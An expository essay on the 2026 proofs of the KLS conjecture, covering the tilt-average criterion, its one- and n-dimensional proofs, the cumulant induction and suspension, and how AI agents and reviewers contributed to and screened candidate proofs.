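Like Song and Zhang's criterion, their proof uses the tilt average of a function $f$. Write $B_d(f)$ for its derivatives of order $d$ at zero tilt, collected in a tensor. The aim is a bound

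$$\|B_d(f)\|\le d!\,c_d\qquad\text{whenever }\mathbb{E}f^2=1,$$

with numbers $c_d$ that are the same in every dimension and grow no faster than a geometric sequence. The first two are available at the start. Isotropy gives $c_1=1$, and Letwin's inequality for quadratic functions gives $c_2^2\le2$.

When the function is linear, these derivatives are cumulants. If $f(x)=\langle x,u\rangle$ for a unit vector $u$, its tilt average is the slope of the logarithm of the moment generating function in the direction $u$, so the average's derivatives of order $d$ are cumulants of order $d+1$. A bound on $c_2$ therefore bounds the third cumulants, and since $(2!)^2\cdot2=8$, it gives the July bound on third moments again. A bound on $c_3$ would bound the fourth cumulants.

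One way to try to bound $c_3$ is to choose an isotropic log-concave measure and a function $f$ with $\mathbb{E}f^2=1$ that together make $\|B_3(f)\|$ as large as possible. (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan maximise a slightly more complicated ratio, with the auxiliary function in the denominator.) At a maximum, no small permitted change can increase the value. One such change is to tilt the measure slightly, or sharpen it by multiplying the density by $e^{-s|x|^2/2}$ for a small $s$, and then shift and rescale it to make it isotropic again. The condition that this doesn't increase the value is an inequality for $\|B_3(f)\|$.

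This inequality contains third and fourth cumulants. We can bound the third cumulants. The fourth are at most $3!\,c_3$, but $c_3$ is the number we are trying to bound.

We can substitute the unknown bound and solve for it, but this works only if its coefficient is less than 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the result were $c_3^2\le10+b\,c_3^2$. If $b=\frac12$, then $c_3^2\le20$. If $b\ge1$, the inequality holds for every value of $c_3$ and gives no information. The next step has the same problem, because a bound on $c_4$ involves the fifth cumulants, and this continues indefinitely.

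An argument isn't necessarily circular just because the same quantity appears on both sides of an inequality. In Klartag's argument, the Poincaré constant bounds the third moments and the third moments bound the Poincaré constant. The resulting inequality is $P\le A\sqrt P$, and because the right side contains only the square root of $P$, dividing by $\sqrt P$ gives the bound $P\le A^2$.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan avoid this problem by also changing $f$. At the maximum, changing $f$ can't increase the value either. They add a small multiple of the linear function $\langle x,u\rangle$ to $f$, this time with $u=B_1(f)$. Since $B_3$ depends linearly on $f$, it changes by the same multiple of a fourth-cumulant tensor, and $B_2$ changes by that multiple of a third-cumulant tensor. The condition for a maximum is now an equation containing third and fourth cumulants in exactly the combination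 that caused the problem. Everything else in the equation is either one of the derivatives $B_d(f)$ or the squared length of $B_1(f)$, which is at most 1. They can therefore replace that combination as a whole, without estimating the fourth cumulants separately.

This works because both conditions hold at the same pair of measure and function, so the cumulants have the same weights in both. If one maximised over measures and functions separately, the weights need not agree. With the circularity gone, the induction gives $c_3^2\le121/4$, and the bound on $c_d^2$ increases by a factor of 22.3 for each additional degree. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proposed the joint maximisation themselves, and AI models helped them develop the argument.

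A reviewer who had seen only the first half of the proof would have been right to call it circular. If the team had dropped every approach with a circular step, they would have dropped a correct proof. A rejection is more useful when it names the missing bound, here an estimate of the fourth cumulants, because someone can then ask whether the proof needs it.

Approaches that fail separately can also work together, as the two alternating kinds of estimate in Song and Zhang's proof suggest. On its own, an approach based on polynomials covers only polynomials, but the Poincaré inequality is about all functions. An approach that uses only curvature has the problem with $1/a$. A search that tried them separately could have marked both as failures, and would have needed a record of what each had achieved to combine them later.

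### How published agent systems reject wrong routes

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, the system that Chaudhuri and colleagues used on the Erdős problems, uses Lean to check each proof attempt, and the model tries again if the check fails. According to Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026), in *KI in der Mathematik*, the agents run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, and the reviewed study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. The system settled 9 of 353 Erdős problems (about 2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (about 9%).

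Estimating the cost of each solved Erdős problem requires the success rate as well as the cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If the system spent $300 on every problem it attempted, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each problem solved, which is still cheap for an open problem.

Lean's error messages show which step failed but not why. The lemma may be false, or it may be true and the model may have written a poor proof of it. Lean also lets a user leave a marked gap in a proof and checks everything around it. A person or an agent can therefore find out whether three unproved lemmas would imply a theorem before trying to prove the lemmas. An outline like this of the circular step above would have immediately shown the missing estimate of the fourth cumulants as a gap that nobody knew how to fill.

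The much simpler agent matched the full system on the Erdős problems, so much of the ability to reject wrong proofs seems to come from Lean itself. People must still choose the problems and check that the formal statement matches the original question, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

*Towards Solving the Gilbert-Pollak Conjecture via Large Language Models* describes a system that makes more use of its failed attempts. The conjecture is about how much adding junctions can shorten a network that joins a set of points in the plane. For the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1, the shortest network without added junctions uses two sides and has length 2. Adding a junction in the middle and joining it to each corner reduces the length to $\sqrt3$, which is about 0.866 of the original. Gilbert and Pollak conjectured in 1968 that no set of points has a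 smaller ratio. The best lower bound had been 0.824 since 1985.

In this system, the researchers decided in advance what form a geometric lemma could take and how a program would test it. The language models propose lemmas of that form rather than whole proofs, and the system converts the lemmas into functions that can certify a lower bound. When the certification fails, the system identifies where the current lemmas are too weak, and the models propose new ones for that place. This loop raised the bound to 0.8559, about three-quarters of the distance to the conjectured value.

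This is closer than the Erdős work to what a search for a KLS proof needs, because a wrong or incomplete attempt leads directly to the next one. KLS also has a natural score, which is how fast the bound on $\psi_n$ grows. A proof that gives $(\log n)^{1/4}$ is better than one that gives $\sqrt{\log n}$, even though neither settles the conjecture. In the Gilbert–Pollak system, a program calculates and certifies the score, whereas for KLS someone has to read a long argument and work out how each constant depends on $n$, and an error there makes the score worthless.

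People can also reject proofs after a model has written them. For the KLS proof by Bizeul and colleagues, ChatGPT found most of the arguments, and three specialists then worked through them until they understood the arguments. This check is demanding, but three people could hardly apply it to a hundred long drafts.

### Screening a hundred routes to one theorem

Given these comparisons, a large number of failures seems ordinary. AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5% of its Erdős problems, leaving 344 of 353 unsolved, and few people would call it a poor system for that. Trying more than 100 approaches to a problem that had been open for 31 years isn't surprising either, and the number alone doesn't show that the agents were weak or that they found the proof by luck. It also can't be turned into a success rate comparable to the 2.5%, because the approaches were all aimed at a single theorem.

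A wide search makes mistakes in checking more dangerous. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 wrong arguments and one right one, always accepts the right one, and mistakenly accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has published an error rate for the agents in this project. About five wrong arguments would pass along with the right one, so an argument that passes would have only about a one-in-six chance of being correct. Adding a second reviewer who is equally good and makes independent mistakes would cut the expected number of wrong arguments that pass to 0.25, and an argument that passes both reviews would have about an 80% chance of being correct. If the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at one in six. A team that lets language models judge a hundred approaches therefore needs a much stricter check at the end than during the search.

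The published systems don't show how Song and Zhang screened their approaches, because those systems worked on problems where a program could reject a wrong answer, and it isn't clear how much of the KLS search had such a check. Song and Zhang's agents may have used Lean, looked for counterexamples, or read one another's arguments, and the two researchers may have decided themselves when to stop an approach.

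A short log would be enough to answer most of these questions. For each approach, it would need to list the statement the agents were trying to prove, the first step that failed, and whether a person or an agent decided to stop. Marking the approaches that someone later revived would make it even more useful.

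## What mathematical idea came out of the work?

The central idea is a criterion for ruling out bottlenecks, which Song and Zhang prove as Theorem 5.1. Shifting the weight of a log-concave measure towards one side changes the average of a function. The criterion bounds the Poincaré constant whenever the derivatives of these averages stay within certain limits for every function. The KLS conjecture therefore follows if all isotropic log-concave measures satisfy the same limits in every dimension.

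### Tilt averages and the criterion

Multiplying the density of $\mu$ by $e^{\langle z,x\rangle}$ and normalising gives the exponential tilt $\mu_z$, which has more of its mass in the direction of $z$. The tilt average of a function $f$ is its mean under $\mu_z$:

$$F_f(z)=\int f\,d\mu_z=\frac{1}{M(z)}\int e^{\langle z,x\rangle}f(x)\,d\mu(x),$$

where the normalising factor $M(z)$ is the mean of $e^{\langle z,x\rangle}$ under $\mu$. At $z=0$ the tilt average is the ordinary mean of $f$, and its first derivative there is the covariance of $f$ with $x$. The criterion uses the derivatives of every order, each divided by a factorial as in a Taylor series:

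$$\mathcal T_d f=\frac{1}{d!}\,\nabla^dF_f(0).$$

In $n$ dimensions, $\mathcal T_df$ is an array of $n^d$ numbers, and $|\mathcal T_df|$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The norm $\|f\|$ is the square root of the mean of $f^2$ under $\mu$.

Bizeul and colleagues state the criterion as follows. Let $\mu$ be log-concave with mean zero and covariance at most the identity, and suppose that for some $R\ge1$

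$$|\mathcal T_df|\le R^d\,\|f\|\qquad\text{for every }d\ge1\text{ and every }f\text{ with finite }\|f\|.$$

Then $C_P(\mu)\le CR^2$, where $C$ is a universal constant. The proof also assumes that the density is smooth and has some positive curvature, but the bound doesn't depend on how much curvature, so a limiting argument removes this assumption.

The condition implies that the Taylor series of $F_f$ converges for all complex $z$ with $|z| < 1/R$. Bizeul and colleagues ask whether complex analysis could prove the criterion directly, but they don't know of such a proof. The power $R^2$ is expected from scaling. Stretching a measure by a factor $s$ multiplies $\mathcal T_df$ by $s^d$, so it multiplies $R$ by $s$. It also multiplies the Poincaré constant by $s^2$.

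### Two examples in one dimension

Checking the condition for every function sounds hopeless, but in one dimension it reduces to the size of one sequence of polynomials. Expand

$$\frac{e^{zx}}{\mathbb E\,e^{zX}}=\sum_{d\ge0}p_d(x)\,z^d .$$

The $p_d$ are the Appell polynomials that Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan obtain by repeated integration. Multiplying by $f$ and averaging gives $\mathcal T_df=\mathbb E[f\,p_d]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of $|\mathcal T_df|^2$ when $\|f\|=1$ is $\mathbb E\,p_d^2$, and a multiple of $p_d$ attains it. Bounding the derivatives of tilt averages is therefore the same as bounding the variances of these polynomials. The same is true in $n$ dimensions.

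For the standard Gaussian, $\mathbb E\,e^{zX}=e^{z^2/2}$, and tilting by $z$ just moves the whole distribution by $z$. The $p_d$ are the Hermite polynomials divided by $d!$. The Hermite polynomial of degree $d$ has variance $d!$, so $\mathbb E\,p_d^2=1/d!$ and

$$|\mathcal T_df|\le\frac{\|f\|}{\sqrt{d!}} .$$

The condition holds with $R=1$, and the bound becomes much stronger than necessary as $d$ grows.

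The exponential distribution is a harder case. Let $Y$ be exponential with mean 1 and $X=Y-1$. Then $\mathbb E\,e^{zX}=e^{-z}/(1-z)$, so the generating function is $(1-z)e^{zY}$ and

$$p_d=\frac{Y^d}{d!}-\frac{Y^{d-1}}{(d-1)!} .$$

Since $\mathbb E\,Y^k=k!$, squaring this and averaging gives

$$\mathbb E\,p_d^2=\binom{2d}{d}-2\binom{2d-1}{d}+\binom{2d-2}{d-1} .$$

The first two terms cancel, which leaves $\binom{2d-2}{d-1}$.

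| $d$ | Gaussian: largest $\lvert\mathcal T_df\rvert^2$ | Exponential: largest $\lvert\mathcal T_df\rvert^2$ | $4^{d-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6 | 16 |
| 4 | 1/24 | 20 | 64 |
| 5 | 1/120 | 70 | 256 |

The value 2 for $d=2$ is the largest possible for any isotropic log-concave measure in any dimension, by Letwin's inequality for quadratic functions. For $d=3$, the exponential gives 6, while Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's general upper bound is 30.25.

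The binomial coefficient is at most $4^{d-1}$, so $|\mathcal T_df|\le2^{d-1}\|f\|$ and the condition holds with $R=2$. No smaller $R$ works, because the entry for $d+1$ in the exponential column is $4-2/d$ times the entry for $d$, and this factor approaches 4 as $d$ grows. The Poincaré constant of the exponential is also 4, so $R^2$ equals $C_P$, as it does for the Gaussian, where both are 1.

The function $f=e^{sx}$ with $s<\frac12$ helps to explain the match for the exponential. Its tilt average is a constant times

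$$\frac{1-z}{1-z-s},$$

which becomes infinite at $z=1-s$. As $s$ approaches $\frac12$, this point also approaches $\frac12$, which is $1/R$. The same functions push the ratio of variance to mean squared gradient up to 4.

Without log-concavity the criterion is false, as a one-dimensional dumbbell shows. Put half the mass very close to $-1$ and half very close to $+1$, with an extremely thin bridge between them, and let $f$ be $-1$ on one side and $+1$ on the other. Its tilt average is nearly

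$$\tanh z=z-\frac{z^3}{3}+\frac{2z^5}{15}-\cdots,$$

whose coefficients are all at most 1 in size. Other functions behave no worse in the limit, since a function on two points is a constant plus a multiple of this one. Yet the Poincaré constant can be as large as we like.

### The proof in one dimension

Bizeul and colleagues give a readable version of Song and Zhang's proof. It takes several pages in $n$ dimensions but is much shorter in one dimension, where the main idea is easier to see.

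Assume that the density is $e^{-V}$ with $V''\ge a>0$, and write $\lambda=1/C_P(\mu)$. Define the operator

$$Lu=u''-V'u',\qquad\text{which satisfies}\qquad\int(-Lu)\,v\,d\mu=\int u'v'\,d\mu .$$

Some function $f$ with mean zero and variance 1 makes the Poincaré inequality an equality. It satisfies $-Lf=\lambda f$, and the mean of $(f')^2$, called its energy, is $\lambda$. (The exponential distribution has no such function, because the ratio of variance to energy approaches 4 without reaching it. This is one reason to start with smooth measures that have positive curvature.) A bad bottleneck makes $\lambda$ tiny, so the goal is a lower bound on $\lambda$.

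The proof builds a chain of functions that starts with $h_1=f$. To get from $h_i$ to $h_{i+1}$, take the derivative of $h_i$, subtract its mean and solve the equation

$$-Lh_{i+1}=\alpha_{i+1}\Big(h_i'-\int h_i'\,d\mu\Big).$$

Choose the number $\alpha_{i+1}$ so that the energy $v_{i+1}$ of $h_{i+1}$ equals the variance of $h_i'$. The energy then falls at each step by exactly the squared mean that was subtracted:

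$$v_i-v_{i+1}=p_i,\qquad p_i=\Big(\int h_i'\,d\mu\Big)^2 .$$

For the Gaussian, $f(x)=x$ and $f'=1$, so all the energy disappears in the first step and the chain stops. For a measure with a tiny $\lambda$, the energy would have to disappear through many small losses, and the proof shows that these can't add up to the total.

Log-concavity guarantees that the energy does disappear. Integrating by parts twice gives

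$$\|Lh_i\|^2\ge\|Lh_{i+1}\|^2+a\,v_i .$$

The left side starts at $\lambda^2$ and can't become negative, so $a(v_1+v_2+\cdots)\le\lambda^2$ and the energies tend to zero. Let $N$ be the first index for which $v_{N+1}<\lambda/2$. More than half the energy has then gone, which means that

$$p_1+\dots+p_N>\frac{\lambda}{2} .$$

The same inequality shows that $\alpha_i^2=\|Lh_i\|^2/v_i\le2\lambda$ for $2\le i\le N$.

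Tilt averages control the size of each loss. Tilting by $z$ replaces $V$ by $V-zx$, so the operator for the tilted measure takes $u$ to $Lu+zu'$. Its output has mean zero under $\mu_z$, and therefore

$$F_{-Lu}(z)=z\,F_{u'}(z).$$

Comparing powers of $z$ shows that the coefficient of degree $d+1$ for $-Lu$ is the coefficient of degree $d$ for $u'$. Going back one step along the chain therefore raises the degree by one and multiplies the coefficient by one of the numbers $\alpha$. Going all the way from $h_i$ back to $f$ gives

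$$p_i=\alpha_2^2\cdots\alpha_i^2\;\lambda^2\,|\mathcal T_if|^2\le(2\lambda)^{i-1}\lambda^2R^{2i}
=\lambda\,(\lambda R^2)\,(2\lambda R^2)^{i-1}.$$

This step uses the condition on derivatives, at degree $i$ for the $i$-th loss. If $\lambda R^2\le\frac14$, the losses would add up to at most $\lambda\cdot\frac14\cdot(1+\frac12+\frac14+\cdots)=\lambda/2$. But they add up to more than $\lambda/2$, so $\lambda R^2>\frac14$, or equivalently $C_P(\mu)<4R^2$.

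As in Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's proof, a smaller curvature $a$ makes the argument run longer but doesn't change the bound.

### What changes in more dimensions

In $n$ dimensions the derivative becomes a gradient, and every step of the chain adds an index, so $h_i$ is an array with $i-1$ indices at each point. The order of these indices causes a difficulty that doesn't arise in one dimension. Second derivatives are symmetric, since differentiating by $x_j$ and then $x_k$ gives the same result as the reverse order, but subtracting a mean and solving for $h_{i+1}$ can break this symmetry. The identity between tilt averages determines only the symmetric part of the array, so it can't rule out a large asymmetric part.

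Bizeul and colleagues deal with this by including the asymmetry in the inequality that forces the energy to disappear. The $n$-dimensional inequality has an extra term $\chi_i$, which measures the failure of symmetry at step $i$, and summing it over the chain gives

$$\chi_1+\chi_2+\cdots\le\lambda^2 .$$

The asymmetry to repair is therefore limited. The proof adds a combinatorial lemma, which states that if an array is symmetric in its first $d$ indices and, separately, in the next $2d$, then averaging it over all orders of its first $2d$ indices reduces its norm by a factor of at most $4^d$.

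With these tools, the proof goes back $d$ steps at a time, which turns a coefficient of degree $d$ into one of degree $2d$. It therefore uses the condition only at degrees 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If $\lambda R^2$ were too small, the weighted error at degree $d$ would be at most $4d/100^d$. Over all powers of 2, these errors would add up to less than $\frac1{20}$, so the loss would again be too small to account for the missing energy. This gives $C_P\le100\,C^2R^2$, where $C$ is a universal constant that the proof doesn't calculate.

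Li and Zadik give a shorter and more explicit argument, which they extract from Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's proof. They solve the equations only among arrays whose gradients are symmetric in all indices, so that there is no asymmetry to repair. If $t_d$ is the largest value of $|\mathcal T_df|$ among functions with $\|f\|=1$, their inequality implies

$$C_P(\mu)\le s+\sum_{d\ge1}\frac{t_d^2}{s^{\,d-1}}\qquad\text{for every }s>0 .$$

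For the Gaussian, the right side of the inequality is $s\,e^{1/s}$, which is smallest at $s=1$, where it equals $e\approx2.72$. The exponential density isn't smooth, so it needs a limiting argument, and taking $s=5$ then gives $5+\sqrt5\approx7.24$. The true constants are 1 for the Gaussian and 4 for the exponential, so both bounds are within a factor of 3 of the true value.

### How version 1 reached a nearly constant bound

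In version 1, Song and Zhang didn't yet have a bound for all degrees with one $R$ for every dimension. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe their argument as combining variance estimates for polynomials of higher degree, a comparison based on curvature, and stochastic localization. The result was

$$\psi_n\le C\,4^{\log^*(n+2)} .$$

Bizeul and colleagues quote the equivalent bound for $C_P$, in which 16 replaces 4 because $C_P$ is comparable to the square of $\psi$.

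The form of the bound shows what each round must achieve. Suppose a round takes a bound $B(\log n)$ and produces

$$B(n)\le4\,B(\log n).$$

Repeating this gives a factor of 4 for every logarithm needed to bring $n$ down to a small number. For $n$ equal to a million, the successive logarithms are about 13.8, 2.6 and 0.97, so three rounds give a factor of $4^3=64$.

The one-dimensional proof above shows where a logarithm can come from. (This is a reconstruction and may differ in detail from Song and Zhang's own argument.) Suppose we can bound $\mathcal T_df$ only up to some degree $D$. For the first $D$ losses we go back to $f$ as before. For a later loss we go back only $D-1$ steps and stop. If $\lambda R^2\le\frac18$, each of these later losses is at most $\frac12\lambda\,4^{-D}$. There are fewer than $N$ of them, and the inequality for the energies gives

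$$N\le\frac{2\lambda}{a}\le\frac2a ,$$

since $\lambda\le1$ for an isotropic measure. The later losses therefore total at most $\lambda\,4^{-D}/a$, while the first $D$ total less than $\lambda/6$. If $4^D\ge3/a$, everything adds up to less than $\lambda/2$, and we reach the same contradiction.

So a measure with curvature $a$ needs polynomial estimates only up to a degree of about $\log(1/a)$. Degree 11 is enough for a curvature of one millionth, and degree 21 for one trillionth. The $n$-dimensional proof allows the same shortcut with different constants.

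An isotropic measure needn't have any curvature, but multiplying its density by $e^{-|x|^2/(2n)}$ adds curvature $1/n$. Most of the mass lies where $|x|^2$ is of order $n$, and there the density changes only by a moderate factor. This suggests that estimates up to degree about $\log n$ should be enough in dimension $n$.

Stochastic localization can help prove those estimates because it gives a measure curvature $t$ by time $t$. If proving the estimates up to degree $D$ requires a bound on the Poincaré constant only for measures with curvature around $1/D$, then the problem for curvature $1/n$ reduces to the problem for curvature $1/\log n$. The next round reduces it to $1/\log\log n$. The rounds stop once the required degree is low enough for Letwin's estimate for quadratic functions to suffice. This fits the account of version 1 by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, who mention an iteration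 of curvature bounds.

Version 1 fell short of the full conjecture because its argument lost a constant factor in each round. Its bound was also weaker than the one from July in any practical dimension. Leaving aside the unspecified constants, $4^{\log^*n}$ falls below $(\log n)^{1/4}$ only when $n$ has more than 470 billion digits. Version 1 was still an advance, because its bound grows more slowly as $n$ goes to infinity and its method needed only one set of estimates that covered all degrees to give a constant bound.

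### Which ingredients were new

Much of the material already existed. *A note on slicing* recounts that Klartag used exponential tilts in 2006 to improve the bound in Bourgain's slicing problem to $n^{1/4}$. Bizeul and colleagues cite Klartag's 2023 paper for the relation between tilts and the operator $L$, and for the estimate of the first loss $p_1$. The Appell polynomials and the integration by parts that brings in the curvature are classical. Letwin's inequality gives the bound at degree 2.

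The chain of functions also has a precedent. In work on higher-order Stein kernels, Max Fathi had turned an average involving an array-valued function $u$ into one involving the gradient of $(-L)^{-1}u$, and each step of the chain does something similar. Bizeul and colleagues call the idea "reminiscent" of Fathi's construction, but the resemblance doesn't show that Song and Zhang, or their agents, started from it.

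The new part is the passage from derivatives of every order to the Poincaré constant, which Bizeul and colleagues could take from version 1. Knowing that such derivatives matter wouldn't have been enough, as an older inequality from statistics shows. Li and Zadik discuss a bound by Schramm and Wein on how well polynomials of limited degree can estimate $f(X)$ from a noisy observation of $X$. It uses the same derivatives, in the sum

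$$\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{t^d}{d!}\,\big|\nabla^dF_f(0)\big|^2=\sum_{d=1}^{D}d!\;t^d\,|\mathcal T_df|^2 ,$$

where $t$ is the strength of the signal. For the KLS conjecture this sum would have to stay below 1 for some fixed $t$, however large $D$ is. If all we know is that $|\mathcal T_df|\le R^d$, the factor $d!$ eventually makes the terms too large for any $t>0$. The Schramm–Wein bound holds for every distribution, whereas Song and Zhang's criterion uses log-concavity and has no such factor.

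The polynomial estimates beyond degree 2 were also new. All three complete proofs depend on both the criterion and estimates of this kind at every order.

None of the papers that explain this work says whether an agent or an author found the criterion, the chain of functions or the iteration in version 1. They credit Song and Zhang, as citations normally do. The later papers give more specific credits, but for other work. Li and Zadik write that AI models generated the proof ideas for their shorter argument. Bizeul and colleagues credit ChatGPT for most of their paper, but their account of the criterion follows Song and Zhang's, so this credit can't show who first thought of the criterion.

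## How did a nearly constant bound become a constant one within days?

Song and Zhang submitted version 1 of their paper, with the bound $\psi_n\le C\,4^{\log^*(n+2)}$, to a preprint server on a Thursday. By Sunday evening two teams had submitted complete proofs of the conjecture to the same server, less than two hours apart. A third team submitted its paper the following Wednesday.

| Submitted in 2026 (universal time) | Paper | Bound |
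|---|---|---|
| 1 October, 10:43 | Song and Zhang, version 1 | $\psi_n\le C\,4^{\log^*(n+2)}$ |
| 4 October, 19:30 | Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec | $C_P\le C$ |
| 4 October, 21:21 | Song and Zhang, version 2 | $\psi_n\le C$ and $C_P\le C'$ |
| 7 October | Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, version 1 | see below |
| 10 November | Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, version 3 | $C_P\le25$ |

The constant 25 appears in the paper's 10 November version, but the first version, dated 7 October, may not have included it. However, Li and Zadik count the paper among three proofs that appeared in October.

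These are submission times. The server releases papers in batches, and a paper submitted on a Sunday normally appears on Monday evening, US time. Zhang uploaded version 2 an hour and 50 minutes after the paper by Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovasz-Simonovits conjecture*, was submitted, so Song and Zhang hadn't seen that paper by then unless the two groups had exchanged drafts privately.

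### How small the gap was

Neither version 1 nor the July paper gives a value for its constant. The comparison of their bounds below sets both constants to 1 and uses natural logarithms.

| $n$ | July bound, $(\ln n)^{1/4}$ | Version 1, $4^{\log^*n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1.9 | 64 |
| $10^{100}$ | 3.9 | 256 |
| $10^{10^{12}}$ | about 1,230 | 1,024 |
| $10^{10^{24}}$ | about 1.2 million | 1,024 |

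Version 1 has the smaller bound only when $\ln n$ exceeds $1024^4$, or about $10^{12}$. Its factor, $4^{\log^*n}$, then stays at 1,024 until the number of digits in $n$ itself has more than 1.6 million digits. For any dimension that a computer could handle, version 1 had already proved a constant bound, and version 2 replaced one unspecified constant with another. But the conjecture requires a single constant that works for every $n$, and $4^{\log^*n}$ eventually exceeds any fixed number.

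Version 1 was nevertheless a large theoretical advance, because the July bound had reached what looked like the limit of the existing method. CNRS's *Lecture 4. Further results*, lecture notes that predate the proof, explains this limit with the product of shifted exponentials. Stochastic localization at time $t$ in effect reveals $X$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $s=1/t$. Given this observation, each coordinate of $X$ has a Gaussian distribution of variance $s$, cut off at $-1$, where the exponential density begins. If the coordinate is larger than about $s$, the cut-off hardly matters and the remaining variance is of order $s$. Any one coordinate is this large with probability only about $e^{-s}$, but with $n$ coordinates, at least one probably is as long as $s\le\log n$.

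The covariance of $\mu_t$ therefore grows to order $\log n$ for this measure, and the best one can hope for in general is that it stays bounded up to a time of order $1/\log n$. Substituting that time into Klartag's estimate $\sqrt{\|\mathrm{Cov}(\mu_t)\|/t}$ gives $C_P\le C\sqrt{\log n}$, or $\psi_n\le C(\log n)^{1/4}$, which is the bound Letwin proved in July. According to the notes, anything lower "would have to rely on different arguments". The measure behind this limit has a Poincaré constant of 4 in every dimension, so it is consistent with the conjecture and limits only this method of proof. Version 1 still used stochastic localization, but it got below the limit by adding estimates for polynomials of higher degree.

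### What version 2 changed

The bound in version 1 has the form one gets from repeated rounds, each of which replaces $n$ by $\log n$ and loses a factor of 4. Version 2 also works in rounds, but their combined loss is bounded by a constant. It alternates between polynomial and curvature estimates, according to *Convexity, the spectrum of free Laplacians and geometric consequences*, and Li and Zadik describe it as recursive.

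A made-up example shows how little this can take. Suppose that a round at size $m$ multiplies the bound by $1+1/m$ instead of 4. Counting up from the smallest, the sizes are 1, 2.7, 15.2 and 3.8 million, each one being $e$ to the power of the one before. The product of the factors is

$$2\times1.37\times1.07\times1.0000003\times\cdots\approx2.92,$$

and it stays below 3 however many rounds there are. A far worse loss of $1+1/\ln m$, starting from the second size, gives the same product, because $\ln m$ runs through the same numbers one round later. The sizes grow so fast that almost any loss that shrinks as $m$ grows is good enough, whereas a loss fixed at 4, or even at 1.01, is not.

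The short descriptions of version 2 don't show whether its losses shrink in this way or whether a new estimate covers all degrees together. Either would be a real change to the proof. At 140 pages, version 2 must do more than adjust one constant in version 1.

### Cumulants of every order

Bizeul and colleagues kept the criterion from version 1 and replaced the rounds with an induction on the order of the cumulants. The criterion requires the Taylor coefficients of tilt averages (the $d$th derivatives divided by $d!$) to grow at most geometrically, with the same $R$ in every dimension. They first prove this for linear functions, whose tilt averages have cumulants as derivatives.

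They use Eldan's original form of stochastic localization, which adjusts the noise to the current covariance $A_t$ of $\mu_t$. The average of $A_t$ is then exactly $e^{-t}$ times the identity, so the measure shrinks at a known rate in every direction. Fix a unit vector $u$ and contract one index of the $m$-th cumulant tensor of $\mu_t$ against it. Let $\mathcal E_m(t)$ be the squared norm of the resulting tensor, with its remaining indices measured in coordinates in which $\mu_t$ has identity covariance.

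Over a short time, the $m$-th cumulant makes a random step whose size depends on the cumulant of order $m+1$. A random step with mean zero increases the average square of a quantity by the average square of the step. The average of $\mathcal E_m$ therefore has a tendency to rise that contains $\mathcal E_{m+1}$. But this average also has to tend to zero in the long run, so the rises can't exceed the falls by much. Adding up over all time gives

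$$\mathcal E_m(0)+\frac12\int_0^\infty\mathbb E\,\mathcal E_{m+1}(t)\,dt\;\le\;Cm^2\int_0^\infty\mathbb E\,\mathcal E_m(t)\,dt+\text{(a term with products of lower cumulants)}.$$

Given a bound on the integral for order $m$, this inequality bounds both the cumulant of order $m$ at time zero, which we want, and the integral for order $m+1$, which we need for the next step. For $m=3$, the July estimate gives an average of at most $8e^{-t}$, so the integral is at most 8 and the induction can begin. The cumulant of order $m+1$ made the first half of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's argument look circular, but here it is on the side of the inequality that we are bounding.

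The products of lower cumulants still need a bound. One factor in each product contains $u$, and the induction bounds its integral over time. The induction also bounds the other factor at every time $t$, as required, because $\mu_t$ becomes another isotropic log-concave measure after rescaling, and the earlier steps cover all such measures.

The number of these products grows quickly with $m$, and the factorials in the target absorb them. Bizeul and colleagues aim for

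$$\mathcal E_m(0)\le b_m=K^{m-1}\big((m-1)!\big)^2 .$$

With this choice, the products fall into $m-3$ groups with the same bound for each. The right-hand side of the inequality comes to at most

$$\Big(\frac{9C}{2K}+\frac{4}{\sqrt K}\Big)\,b_m .$$

If $K$ is at least $9C$ and at least 64, neither term in the brackets exceeds one half, and the induction closes with the same $K$ at every order. The dimension doesn't appear in this calculation. Version 1 lost a factor in every round, but here each step proves exactly the bound that the next step needs.

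### From linear functions to all functions

The criterion concerns every function $f$, but the cumulant bound covers only linear ones. Bizeul and colleagues handle nonlinear functions with a construction they call suspension, which makes $f$ into a coordinate of a larger space.

Take a smooth $f$ with mean zero and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with every coordinate of $X$. Draw $N$ independent copies $X_1,\dots,X_N$ of $X$ and define one extra coordinate

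$$S=\frac1\sigma\left(\frac{f(X_1)+\dots+f(X_N)}{\sqrt N}+\eta\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is small independent noise with density proportional to $e^{-\beta|s|}$, and setting $\sigma^2=1+2/\beta^2$ gives $S$ variance 1. The vector $(S,X_1,\dots,X_N)$ has $Nn+1$ coordinates and is isotropic.

It also has to be log-concave, which isn't obvious, since $f$ may curve in any direction. But each copy of $f$ has weight only $\beta/\sqrt N$, so if $N$ is large enough, the curvature $a$ of the original measure outweighs the curvature that $f$ adds. When the second derivatives of $f$ are at most $M$ in size, $N\ge(\beta M/a)^2$ is enough. With $a=10^{-6}$, $M=1$ and $\beta=10$, that is $10^{14}$ copies.

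Now consider the cumulant of order $d+1$ with one index in the direction of $S$. It contains $N$ separate copies of the array $\mathcal T_df$, each multiplied by $d!/(\sigma\sqrt N)$. Adding up the squares gives $(d!)^2|\mathcal T_df|^2/\sigma^2$, and $N$ has cancelled. The cumulant bound limits this to $K^d(d!)^2$, and letting $\beta$ go to infinity brings $\sigma$ down to 1. A general $f$ also has a linear part, which costs a factor of 2, so

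$$|\mathcal T_df|^2\le2K^d\,\|f\|^2 .$$

The criterion holds with $R=\sqrt{2K}$, and the conjecture follows.

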